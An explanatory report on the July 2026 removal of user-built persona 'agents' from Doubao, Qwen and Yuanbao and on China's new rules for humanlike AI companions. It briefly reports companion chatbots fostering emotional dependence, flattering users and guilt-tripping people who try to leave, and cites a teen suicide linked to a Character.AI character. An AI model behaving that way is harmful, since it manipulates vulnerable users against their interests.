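# The July 2026 shutdown of AI companion features at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

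## What were the AI agents in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao?

ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao are general-purpose AI assistant apps, China's counterparts to ChatGPT. Their AI agents were characters with a fixed personality that people could build and talk to. The three companies removed this feature in June and July 2026. Tencent ended Yuanbao's on June 30. ByteDance and Alibaba chose July 15 as the final date for theirs, the day China's first national rules on humanlike AI services took effect.

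The apps called these characters 智能体 (zhinengti), which English-language reports translate as "agents". Each agent was a chatbot with its own name and character, available inside the app alongside the ordinary assistant. Users could turn a general-purpose chatbot into a named assistant, tutor, role-play character or companion whose persona and tone stayed the same from one conversation to the next (Chen, *Are we human?*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The agents were similar to the characters on the American role-play app Character.AI and to custom GPTs inside ChatGPT. Alibaba's app, Qwen, also goes by its Chinese name, Qianwen, the spelling in Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026).

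### How a user made an agent

Users could create an agent without programming by filling in some settings, then start talking to it. Doubao's settings covered the agent's identity, tone, field of expertise and manner of speaking, along with rules for it to follow, according to the technology news site IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). 付 and 冯 (2026), two reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, tried the feature on July 4, while it was still running. They found that a Doubao user gave the agent a role and a name, then either picked a voice from a list or cloned their own for the agent to speak in (*多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！南都曾揭露虚拟伴侣乱象*).

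For example, someone who wanted company in the evenings might have described the agent as an older sister called Lan, a dry, patient night-shift nurse who answered in short sentences and never lectured. Someone preparing for an exam might have described it as a strict examiner who corrected every mistake in English before going on.

Persona chatbots generally run on the same kind of language model as an ordinary assistant. The app gives the model the user's settings as standing instructions, along with some of the earlier conversation, and the model writes the next reply in character. The user does not retrain the model, though people often say they have "trained" their agent.

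An agent felt like a particular person largely because of its past conversations with the user. IT之家 noted that each Doubao agent kept its own memory and that switching between agents did not mix their contexts. If a user told the night nurse about a bad week at school, the English examiner had no access to that conversation.

An agent's behavior also depended on the underlying model. *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), an article from the newspaper Economic Observer republished by the business site 虎嗅网, reports that developers of companion apps for overseas markets get complaints when they switch to a new model, even a more capable one. Users complain because the character they had grown attached to no longer behaves as before. An agent was thus a combination of settings, history and model, and a user who wanted to keep one could copy out only the settings and history.

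### Who made the agents, and for what purpose

Doubao and Qwen users could chat with agents made by the companies or by other users, without building their own. In Qwen, 付 and 冯 found many official agents, each of which opened a chat as soon as the user selected it, and many more that users had built and made public. Yuanbao put the feature under the heading "AI apps". One of the popular characters there was Xiangliu, from the fantasy drama 长相思 (*Lost You Forever*). 李 (2026) reported in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* that the character's removal in June set off complaints on social media.

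The agents also differed in purpose. Companion agents provided company, romance, role-play or emotional support, while tool agents did jobs such as tutoring, translation or drafting. The shutdown covered both kinds. *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (鲍, 2026) lists role-play characters, personal assistants and specialised tools among the agents affected. ByteDance had never presented the feature solely as a companionship product, and *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (钛媒体, 2026) describes interactive characters for work, daily life and entertainment.

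It is less clear what people mainly used the agents for, and press accounts differ. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026), in the English edition of the business news outlet Yicai, described them as personas that individual users had made, mainly for emotional companionship. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), a summary of Caixin's reporting, listed role-play, language learning and scenario-based writing. Neither account gives a breakdown of use, and the companies have not published one. Lv's emphasis on companionship fits the reaction to the shutdown, in which attachment was the most prominent theme. But that reaction may underrepresent other uses, since people who lose a translation helper have less reason to write about it online.

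The two kinds would have been hard to count separately, because users built both on the same settings page and an agent could drift from one use to the other. 虎嗅网 notes that users could coax tool agents into becoming emotional partners. *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, published by the American legal site Just Security, likewise observes that a writing assistant can turn into a confidant. The distinction matters under the new rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which cover services that provide "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tutoring and office tools that do not.

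Alibaba divided its agents differently, by who had made them as well as by what they did. Its notice to Qwen users, which Chen quotes, set a cut-off of July 10 for "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" and July 15 for all other agents. Under that division, a user-built vocabulary drill shut down on the same day as a user-built virtual boyfriend, five days before an official tool agent.

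### What people did with them

Much of the companion use was ordinary daily conversation. 虎嗅网 describes a student, whom it calls Ruirui, who was about to enter her last year of high school. Other pupils had bullied her, and she had talked for more than 200 days with a character she designed herself. Its replies comforted her in a way that the people around her had not. Just Security found other users, on the social platform Rednote, who had come to see a customised companion as a lover over two years of daily conversation.

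Some users modelled agents on dead relatives or partners. Just Security describes users mourning these agents, which they had shaped over years to speak in the lost person's voice. "Voice" may mean the person's way of talking more than their sound, since the cloning option that Southern Metropolis Daily reporters described was for the user's own voice. Users could approximate a person's way of talking with the ordinary settings, by writing down the person's background, pet names and turns of phrase and correcting the agent's mistakes. Fortune (2026) also lists re-creations of dead loved ones among the AI companions in use in China, though it describes the whole market and not only these three apps.

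Other agents were language tutors. They let learners practice speaking English at any hour, and kept to a fixed role and level of English.

### Why the word "agent" misled readers abroad

In the companies' notices, the AI agents in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao were humanlike characters that ordinary users had made. By 2026 most English-speaking readers understood an AI agent to be software that carries out a task in several steps on a person's behalf, such as booking a flight or working through a spreadsheet. Chinese uses the same word, 智能体, for both. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026) explains the difference even though its readers are Chinese, and defines the general sense as a program that takes in information, plans steps, calls on other software tools and completes a goal.

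In these consumer apps, at least, characters were called agents before autonomous software was. ByteDance released Doubao in August 2023. Zhang (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, that by May 2024 it had overtaken Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, in popularity. People were building agents on Doubao by the millions in 2024. Autonomous agents became a mainstream product only in 2025, as China Economic Review points out, and by then the name was already established for the characters.

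Some English headlines lost the context that showed which kind of agent was meant. The headline of TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) does not specify the kind, and the full headline of Chen's article described the two companies as "disabling AI agents in China". English-language readers could easily have concluded that China was switching off the technology its companies were racing to sell. Alibaba was in fact expanding it. On June 3, a month before its shutdown notice, the company opened Qwen to agents from outside businesses, and 鲍 names Luckin Coffee, KFC and China Eastern Airlines among the first to test their services there. Caixin's English headline used the more accurate phrase "persona chatbots".

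### How many people used them

Several large numbers appear in coverage of the shutdown, and almost all of them count something other than users of companion agents.

The oldest figure is from 2024, when people had created more than 8 million agents on Doubao and the app had 26 million monthly users, according to official figures in 环球网's *豆包大模型披露评测成绩,较上一代提升19%* (2024). That is roughly one agent for every three monthly users, which suggests that building agents was not a fringe activity. It does not mean that a third of users had built one, because a single person could make a dozen. Nor does it show how much the agents were used, since people could abandon most of the ones they made, while a popular public agent might have a very large audience. 虎嗅网 reports that most users of Chinese companion products settle on two or three characters.

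The most widely quoted figures count everyone who opened the app during the month, from a person who asked Doubao for one recipe to Ruirui, with her 200 days of conversation. The research firm QuestMobile put Doubao at 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen at 166 million, according to 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). DeepSeek was third with 127 million, so Yuanbao had fewer. QuestMobile's half-year report, which TechNode (2026) covered on July 14, the eve of the shutdown, put Doubao at 382 million and Qwen at 167 million.

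Adding up the apps' user counts also doesn't show how many people the shutdown affected, because many people evidently use more than one app. In the half-year report, Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek have a combined 679 million users, but QuestMobile counted only 499 million users across all of China's AI-native apps (standalone apps, as opposed to AI features inside other software).

According to the same report, users of AI-native apps spent an average of 183 minutes a month in them over about 93 uses, or six minutes a day and two minutes a visit. Such short visits are typical of people looking things up. Heavy companion use involves much longer sessions, which 虎嗅网 puts at two to three hours on some Chinese companion apps. The low average suggests that very heavy users were a small share of the 345 million total, but even one percent would be about 3.5 million people.

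None of the three companies has published how many people used companion agents, how often, or for how long. Just Security wrote that "millions of users" had built relationships with their personas, and other reports put the number in the tens of millions, but these are press estimates. Millions is plausible, given how many agents people had already made by 2024 and how much the apps have grown since. Tens of millions is possible if it includes everyone who ever chatted with a role-play character, but much harder to believe as the number of people with a lasting attachment to one.

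## What did the July 15 rules require of such features?

The Interim Measures regulate AI companions for adults but do not ban them. After July 15, 2026, a company in China could still offer an adult an AI boyfriend, but it had to make clear that the boyfriend was software, guard against dependence, step in if the user was in danger, and report to the regulator on its safeguards. The only companions the rules forbid outright are virtual partners and relatives for minors, a limit stated in the headline of Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

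### From draft to final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25, 2026. It issued the final version on April 10 with the state planning commission, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. Companies had a little over three months before the rules took effect, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic*.

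Emotional dependence was a concern from the start. Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) of Xiamen University cite state media reports from June 2025 that the Chinese chat app 筑梦岛 (Zhumengdao) had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrists.

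The CAC also wanted the industry to grow, and the final text encourages providers to expand in childcare and company for the elderly. An official quoted in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) pointed to both uses, while listing harm to minors and risks to health among the reasons for the rules.

环球网 republished the draft in full, and the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated all 32 articles of the final text. The two versions differ on several points that matter for agents:

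| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Humanlike AI that interacts emotionally with people | Humanlike AI that provides sustained emotional interaction |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | No such ban; duty to give guidance and safety warnings |
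| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, by means it can choose |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| New fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC tightened the rules for minors and relaxed several others. Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to soften the training clause, because almost all the companies use conversations to improve their models. They also reported that the scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the human takeover, warning that a stranger appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

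The change for older users affects people who modelled an agent on someone who had died. The draft would have barred a provider from offering a 70-year-old widow an agent that spoke as her husband, but the final text has no such ban. The CAC was separately consulting on rules for digital virtual humans that would limit the use of dead people's likenesses, according to a commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.

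### Which services the rules cover

Under Article 2, the rules apply to AI services for the public in China that simulate a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction. The article gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples, whether in text, images, audio or video. Han Kun considers "sustained" the key word because it separates long-term companionship from a single conversation with a customer service bot.

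The same article excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. The rules therefore apply to an AI English tutor that also provides sustained emotional support in a humanlike way.

The draft had neither the word "sustained" nor the list of exclusions. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that the draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot, because most sound like people and will respond to emotion when a user brings it up. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the final scope is also narrower than that of China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. The 2023 regulation still applies, so ordinary assistants that the Interim Measures don't cover are still regulated.

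### What a provider has to do

The duties fall on the provider of the service, and the text makes no exception for characters that users wrote. On that reading, ByteDance would have been responsible for how a user-made boyfriend behaved on Doubao, even though the company had not designed the character's personality. But the final text does not define "provider". Dong and Wang criticise this because it leaves unclear how an app's operator and the supplier of its underlying model should divide the duties.

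**Dependence.** Article 8 prohibits "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Translations differ on whether these are joined by "and" or "or". Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or", which would make each one a violation on its own. Latham & Watkins uses "and", and City-Yuwa's Japanese version is closer to that reading. If "and" is right, a regulator might have to show that a user's real relationships had been damaged.

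Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction. Providers must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

These duties are hard to check by reading individual messages. Ma (2026) argues in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* that the effect of an emotional reply depends on its strength, frequency and timing. The message "I missed you today" is harmless once, but more worrying if the agent sends it every time the user has spent an evening with friends.

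**Disclosure and time limits.** Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time. Article 18 applies this reminder to all users, although Latham & Watkins lists it among the measures for dependent users. Most visits to Chinese AI apps are far too short to trigger it, so it would mainly reach heavy users of companions.

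The reminder does not force users to stop, but those who want to leave must be able to do so easily, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and the agent may not keep talking to hold them back. Xin Yanyan, a Fudan University researcher, describes the problem behind this duty in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). She cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation.

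Providers must watch for signs that a user is in danger, while protecting the user's privacy. If the user seems to be in extreme distress, the agent must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 tells providers to collect necessary information such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact.

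**Minors.** The ban on virtual partners and relatives applies to everyone under 18, even with a parent's permission. Other services covered by the rules need a guardian's consent for users under 14. Providers must also take effective steps to identify minors, then move them into a minor mode or take other measures that national rules prescribe. They must offer a way to appeal, since they could mistake an adult for a minor.

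The minor mode includes time limits and regular reminders about the real world. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending.

The rules are less clear about minors whose agent is a friend. They ban "virtual intimate relationships" and give relatives and partners as examples. The rules might have let Ruirui, the bullied high-school student, keep her character as a friend, but a cautious provider could have considered such a close friendship intimate.

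The rules base extra protection mainly on age. Older users must get clear safety warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. Dong and Wang object that the rules have no comparable provisions for adults with intellectual disabilities or mental illness, who may be just as vulnerable to an agent that agrees with everything they say.

The rules require providers to let users copy and delete their conversation history. Providers may not share it with third parties without clear consent, unless the law says otherwise. They must also announce the end of a service in advance where they can.

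### Safety assessments and penalties

A provider has to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it:

- launches a humanlike interaction service or adds related functions
- makes a major change to the service through new technology
- reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- faces a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest

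The CAC can add further cases, and regulators at provincial level or above can order an assessment at any time.

Doubao and Qwen had launched their agents long before July 15, but the user thresholds could still apply to them. The rules include no method for counting users when a companion feature is part of a larger app. Even counting only the features' own users, each almost certainly had more than 100,000, which is about 0.03% of Doubao's monthly users in March 2026 and 0.06% of Qwen's.

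The assessment covers the service's safeguards, its training data and how it identifies and handles crises. It also covers the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, protections for minors and the elderly, complaints, and whether the provider has fixed serious problems found earlier. Just Security points out that emotional dependence, the main concern behind the rules, is not a separate category. It might show up indirectly, for instance in the figures on time spent. The draft would have required providers to assess their compliance with nearly all of their duties, including those on dependence.

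Provincial regulators review the reports on paper every year. They can order a new assessment if a provider has not done one properly, and inspect the provider on site if they think it necessary. The rules do not expressly require a regulator to approve the report before a service can launch.

App stores must also verify the safety assessment and other filings of any app that offers humanlike interaction, including the algorithm filing, a registration that earlier rules already required of Chinese internet companies. If an app breaks the rules, the store must take action, such as refusing to list it, attaching a warning, suspending it or removing it.

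Where other laws already set a penalty, regulators apply those laws. Otherwise they can issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at about $30,000, a trivial amount for ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, so an order to stop the service would matter much more to them.

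### A boyfriend and an English tutor

Suppose a 25-year-old woman writes the settings for an AI boyfriend, giving it a name, a sense of humour and a habit of asking about her day, and talks to it every night. The rules clearly apply because the character imitates a person, offers affection and continues the relationship from one conversation to the next. The company can still offer it to her, but must meet the duties on dependence, disclosure and crises. If she were 16, the company could not offer it to her at all.

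If she creates a strict English examiner instead, the exclusion for education applies, because correcting grammar is not emotional interaction. This is true even if the examiner has a personality and she practises with it every night for a year.

Then she fails an exam and tells the examiner that her parents are furious, and it comforts her. The next evening it remembers what happened and asks how she is feeling. Within a few weeks they spend half of each lesson talking about her family. Nobody has changed the settings, and the agent still teaches English. The Interim Measures do not say how much emotional support, over how long, would bring it within their scope.

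While the rules were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a test for emotional interaction. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, an exchange would qualify if it met any two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotion, the result affects its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. The examiner could meet that test on the first evening if it detected her distress and adjusted its answer. The regulator would still have to decide when such exchanges became sustained.

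Dong and Wang look at the relationship as a whole. They give four signs of emotional interaction: it continues over time, responds to the particular user, goes beyond the task into comfort or companionship, and has a main purpose other than getting something done. The examiner now shows the first three. Its main purpose is still to teach English, but Dong and Wang say a service need not show all four.

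They also propose rewriting Article 2 to cover services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. The examiner would seem to fall outside that definition, especially since their list of exclusions names tools that explain lessons. But their list of inclusions names services that simulate particular social relationships, such as teacher and student, so an English tutor with a strong personality could fit both lists.

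If the rules cover the examiner, a 13-year-old needs a guardian's consent to use it, and its users count toward the threshold for a safety assessment. The company can't tell whether the rules apply from the settings alone, because the examiner's settings never changed. It would have to monitor how conversations develop, and Xin considers the proper limits of such intervention an open question.

### Why the key terms remain vague

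In a January 2026 commentary on the draft rules, Jia and Long (2026), also of Han Kun, wrote that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. The CAC later added "sustained" and the exclusions, which settle simple cases such as customer service. Dong and Wang still call the concept highly abstract and vague. They worry that regulators could apply strict rules to low-risk tools, which would raise costs for companies and draw attention away from services that do foster dependence. Just Security also describes the term as murky and notes that the rules leave much of the judgment to providers.

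One argument for a broad definition is that if the rules exempted every product labelled as educational, a company could avoid them by selling an AI boyfriend as a conversation tutor. Chinese regulators also often write general rules and leave the details to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan explain that this can make regulation easier to adapt as the technology changes.

This approach works best when the standards are ready in time. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and their accompanying national standard both took effect on September 1, 2025. For humanlike interaction, the standards committee TC260 had invited submissions for a standard by February 2026. But on July 29, two weeks after the rules took effect, Economic Information Daily reported that Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for work on supporting standards. The companies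 therefore probably had no finished standard for determining which of their agents the rules covered.

In late November, Ma was still asking how a standard could turn a phrase like "excessively catering to users" into something a company can test, and whether its requirements should apply to the model's maker, the company that adapts the model or the app's operator. Cui (2026), in *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, also wanted more detail on users' rights, including separate controls for adjusting the features that most strengthen users' emotional bond with an agent.

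## When did each company announce the shutdown, and how much warning did users get?

In mid-June, Tencent announced that it would shut down Yuanbao's agents about two weeks later. ByteDance followed on the evening of Friday, July 3, and gave Doubao users 12 days' warning. Alibaba set the shortest deadline. In its July 4 notices, it told Qwen users that it would remove humanlike agents and everything users had built themselves in six days, and the rest in 11 days.

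| App and agents | Date of notice | End date | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao, all agents | Mid-June | June 30 | About two weeks |
| Doubao, all agents | July 3, evening | July 15 | 12 days |
| Qwen, humanlike and user-made agents | July 4 | July 10 | 6 days |
| Qwen, all other agents | July 4 | July 15 | 11 days |

The Qwen figures are the least certain, because part of Alibaba's plan was public by July 1.

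### Tencent's notice in June

In its notice, Tencent described the shutdown as an adjustment to "AI apps", the part of Yuanbao that held the agents. It told users to save their conversations to their own devices in good time, according to 付 and 冯. 李 dates the notice to mid-June (中旬, the 11th to the 20th), so users had between 10 and 19 days' warning.

Some Yuanbao users may have had less warning. Xiangliu, a fantasy-drama character whose removal upset many users, disappeared in June along with other popular characters. The complaints may describe the general shutdown on June 30, but if Tencent removed these characters earlier, their users lost them before the date in the notice.

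NetEase Cloud Music gave its users more warning, about four weeks. It announced in mid-June that it would close 妙时 (Miaoshi), a whole companion app rather than a single feature, at midnight on July 14, one day before the new rules took effect.

### ByteDance's notice on July 3

IT之家 published the contents of Doubao's notice at 22:21 on Friday, July 3, and wrote that ByteDance had issued it that evening. Chen also dates the notice to that night, but Caixin and TechNode date the Doubao and Qwen announcements to Saturday, July 4.

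IT之家 reported on the notice on Friday night, so it must have gone up before Saturday. The Saturday date may reflect when most people heard. 林 (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter, wrote in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* that many users received notices from both apps on July 4. A Doubao user who first saw the news that morning had 11 days left.

ByteDance did not immediately stop users from creating new agents. 付 and 冯 tried Doubao on July 4 and found that users could still create one, though an agent made that day would have lasted 11 days.

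### Alibaba's two deadlines

Alibaba had stopped Qwen users from creating agents by the morning of July 1, according to a report published at 09:57 that day by 凤凰网科技 (2026), *千问功能重大调整，不再支持用户创建智能体*, which cited the outlet 读佳. The report said that Alibaba would also remove existing humanlike agents "before mid-July", without giving an exact day, and that users would then lose access to their settings and past conversations.

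That report and the notice that became widely known three days later describe the same losses in almost the same words, and both suggest saving content by copying it or taking screenshots. Alibaba had therefore probably told some users about its plan by July 1, in the app or elsewhere. The text may have changed afterwards, because the July 1 report attributes the decision to "product function adjustments" and the later notice gives a different reason.

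This also explains why sources seem to disagree about which company moved first. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), a briefing dated July 7, presents ByteDance's withdrawal as the newer development and mentions that Trivium had told its readers about Alibaba's the week before. In Chen's account, Doubao's notice came on Friday night and Qwen's on Saturday morning. Both can be right, because news of Alibaba's plan came out first but ByteDance was probably the first to publish an exact end date.

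The July 10 deadline appeared in the press on the morning of July 4. 钛媒体's *千问：拟人化互动类智能体及用户自建智能体功能将于7月10日正式下线* (2026) reported it at 10:53, and National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) followed ten minutes later. Alibaba may have posted the notice somewhat earlier, since these are only the times of the news reports. A user who read the July 1 report had nine days' warning but no firm date.

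Alibaba sent a reminder to users' phones that Qwen's "agent functions and services" would end on July 15, and posted a notice on the platform that humanlike and user-made agents would end on July 10. National Business Daily reported both messages, but the articles by 李, by 付 and 冯, and by 林 in Southern Metropolis Daily that day mentioned only July 15.

If several reporters at a major newspaper gave only the later date, some users probably missed the earlier one too. For example, a user who had built Lan, the night-shift nurse, in Qwen and read only the reminder might have set aside the weekend of July 11 to save their conversations, but Alibaba was due to have removed the agent by then.

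The notice was also unclear about when some of Alibaba's own agents would end. "Humanlike" official agents would end on July 10 and other official agents on July 15, but the published wording does not define "humanlike". Someone practising English with an official tutor that had a name and a personality could not be sure which date applied.

### The reasons the companies gave

ByteDance attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", in Chen's translation, and Alibaba attributed its July 10 closure to "feature upgrades and maintenance". Neither company mentioned the Interim Measures in the wording the press reported. According to IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026), Alibaba referred to "laws and regulations" only in connection with deleting users' data.

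Tencent also called its change an adjustment. On June 18, NetEase's customer service described Miaoshi's closure as a normal adjustment in the development of the business.

Some English-language reports give a different explanation from the one in the notices. Lv wrote that ByteDance and Alibaba had both cited uncertainty about the new rules. Trivium China wrote that Alibaba was taking the agents offline until it could work out how to comply, and that ByteDance was acting for the same reason. The companies may have said this elsewhere, or the writers may have been describing what they understood the motive to be.

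Chinese reporters were generally more careful to separate the two. 李 and Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) both pointed out that July 15 was the day the rules took effect. The matching dates are strong evidence of a connection, but users had to infer it themselves.

The official reasons also left it unclear whether the agents might come back. "Maintenance" usually means a temporary interruption, but Alibaba described the agents as formally going offline and planned to delete the related data. 林 asked whether tool agents might return, but neither Qwen nor Yuanbao had replied when the article came out on the evening of July 4.

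### Errors in the reported dates

Lv dates the ByteDance and Alibaba notices to June 3, which would have given users six weeks' warning, but almost certainly meant July 3. IT之家 reported Doubao's notice as new on the evening of July 3, and 凤凰网科技 was still treating Alibaba's plan as news on July 1, so July 3 fits only Doubao's notice.

Users of Doubao and of Qwen's official tool agents got about ten days' warning, the figure some accounts give, but people with Qwen companions got six.

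July 15 was also not the shutdown date for all three companies. Tencent ended Yuanbao's agents on June 30, and The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) also places their removal in June. Alibaba's own notice set July 10 as the end date for agents that Qwen users had built, although Lv and National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026) both give July 15.

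TechNode makes a similar mistake about user data. It says both Doubao and Qwen users could view or recover their old conversations until October 15. That was Doubao's deadline. According to Alibaba's notice, Qwen users lost access on the day the agents closed.

### Whether the closures happened on schedule

Reports after June 30 confirm that Tencent had closed Yuanbao's agents. 付 and 冯 described the service as already offline on July 4, and 林 gave June 30 as the date it went offline.

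The evidence for the other two companies is weaker. MLex's *China AI chat apps pull agent features ahead of emotional-companion rules* (2026) came out on the afternoon of July 10, China time, the day of Qwen's first deadline. It describes Alibaba's closure as a plan for July 15 and does not mention that some agents were due to end on July 10. In an article published at 8 p.m. on July 15, 宋 and 温 wrote that Yuanbao's agents had gone offline on June 30, but that Doubao and Qwen had "announced" closures for July 15. They did not describe what users saw in either app. The deadlines of July 10 and July 15 are therefore firm, but these reports do not show what time the agents stopped replying or whether every agent stopped on schedule.

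NetEase had specified midnight for Miaoshi, but the published wording of the Doubao and Qwen notices gives only a day. A user planning a last conversation could not tell whether an agent would still be there on the final evening.

### Did the law require advance notice?

Article 20 of the Interim Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires a provider to tell users before it stops offering a humanlike interaction service. If it cannot, it must promptly publish a notice that the service has stopped. The Measures set no minimum notice period.

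The article does not specify how the provider must tell users or require it to give a reason. One day's warning would apparently be enough. The exception for providers that cannot give advance notice is probably for emergencies. Article 24, for example, requires a provider that discovers a serious safety risk to take steps such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and waiting two weeks would defeat the purpose.

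Article 20 was not yet in force for most of these closures. The rules took effect on July 15, after Tencent had closed Yuanbao's agents and after Qwen's July 10 deadline, so the Qwen users with the shortest warning had no right to notice under the article. Article 20 could have applied to agents that closed on July 15 if the service was still running when the day began and the agents fell within the scope of the rules.

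All three companies would have met Article 20's notice requirement anyway, because each announced its closure in advance. Alibaba's case is the weakest, because it issued separate messages and a user who saw only the reminder would have had the wrong closing date for a companion. But Alibaba did publish the correct date, and Article 20 does not say how clear a notice must be.

Article 10 might support a stricter standard. It makes providers responsible for safety throughout the life of a service, including its termination, and requires them to be able to protect users' mental health. A regulator could argue that a company closing a companion service should therefore consider how users will cope with losing it. But the article does not specify what that would involve, and like Article 20, it did not apply until July 15.

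The notices therefore met a very low standard, and the companies could probably have given more warning. They had the final rules 96 days before those rules took effect. Doubao users learned of the closure 12 days before the rules took effect, and Qwen users with companions learned their exact deadline only six days before it. The companies may not have decided until late June or early July, and they have not explained the timing. But NetEase was preparing for the same effective date and gave Miaoshi's users about four weeks' notice.

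## What was deleted, and what could users save?

Doubao users could view their old agents and save what they wanted until October 15, 2026, three months after the agents were due to stop replying. Qwen and Yuanbao users lost access when their agents closed. Alibaba and Tencent said they would then delete the data, while ByteDance said only that it would handle the data under its privacy policy. In the wording the press published, none of the three companies gave a date by which the data would be removed from its servers.

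### What each company said about the data

| | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to old chats ended | After October 15 | July 10 or July 15, depending on the agent | June 30 |
| What the company would do next | "Handle" the data under its privacy policy | Delete the data according to law | Clear the chats under its data rules |
| Date for deletion | None | None | None |
| Suggested ways to save | Screenshots, shared text | Copying, screenshots, export | Saving to the user's own device |

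Doubao's terms allowed the most access and were the vaguest about deletion. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* says that after July 15 users could read their past conversations but not add to them. ByteDance wrote that after October 15 users would no longer be able to view or recover the data "in Doubao".

ByteDance's notice used the verb 处理 (chuli), which means to handle or process. China's Personal Information Protection Law defines the same word to include both storing and deleting personal information. ByteDance could therefore keep the conversations on its servers after October 15 without contradicting its notice, as long as users could no longer open them in the app.

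Several reports presented this wording as a promise to delete the data. 证券时报's *就在本月15日！豆包、千问：智能体功能将下线* and 北京商报's *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (2026) both say that ByteDance would clear all the data on October 15. 虎嗅网 wrote that ByteDance would completely destroy anything users had not backed up. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* (2026), a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the data "unrecoverable" but omits the qualification "in Doubao".

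The privacy policy may not settle the date either. Hu (2024), in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age*, examined the March 2024 version, in which ByteDance listed the content of dialogues among the data it collected and promised to keep personal information only "for the period necessary to provide Doubao services". If the agents were a separate service, that period ended when they closed. But if the service is Doubao as a whole, which is still running, the phrase sets no clear limit. ByteDance may also have changed the policy since 2024.

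Alibaba made a firmer commitment by saying outright that it would delete the data. According to 林, Tencent told Yuanbao users that it would stop displaying their conversations and clear them under the platform's data-handling rules. The wording 林 reports does not mention agent settings.

A Qwen user who relied on TechNode's mistaken October 15 date and put off saving until August would have lost access weeks earlier.

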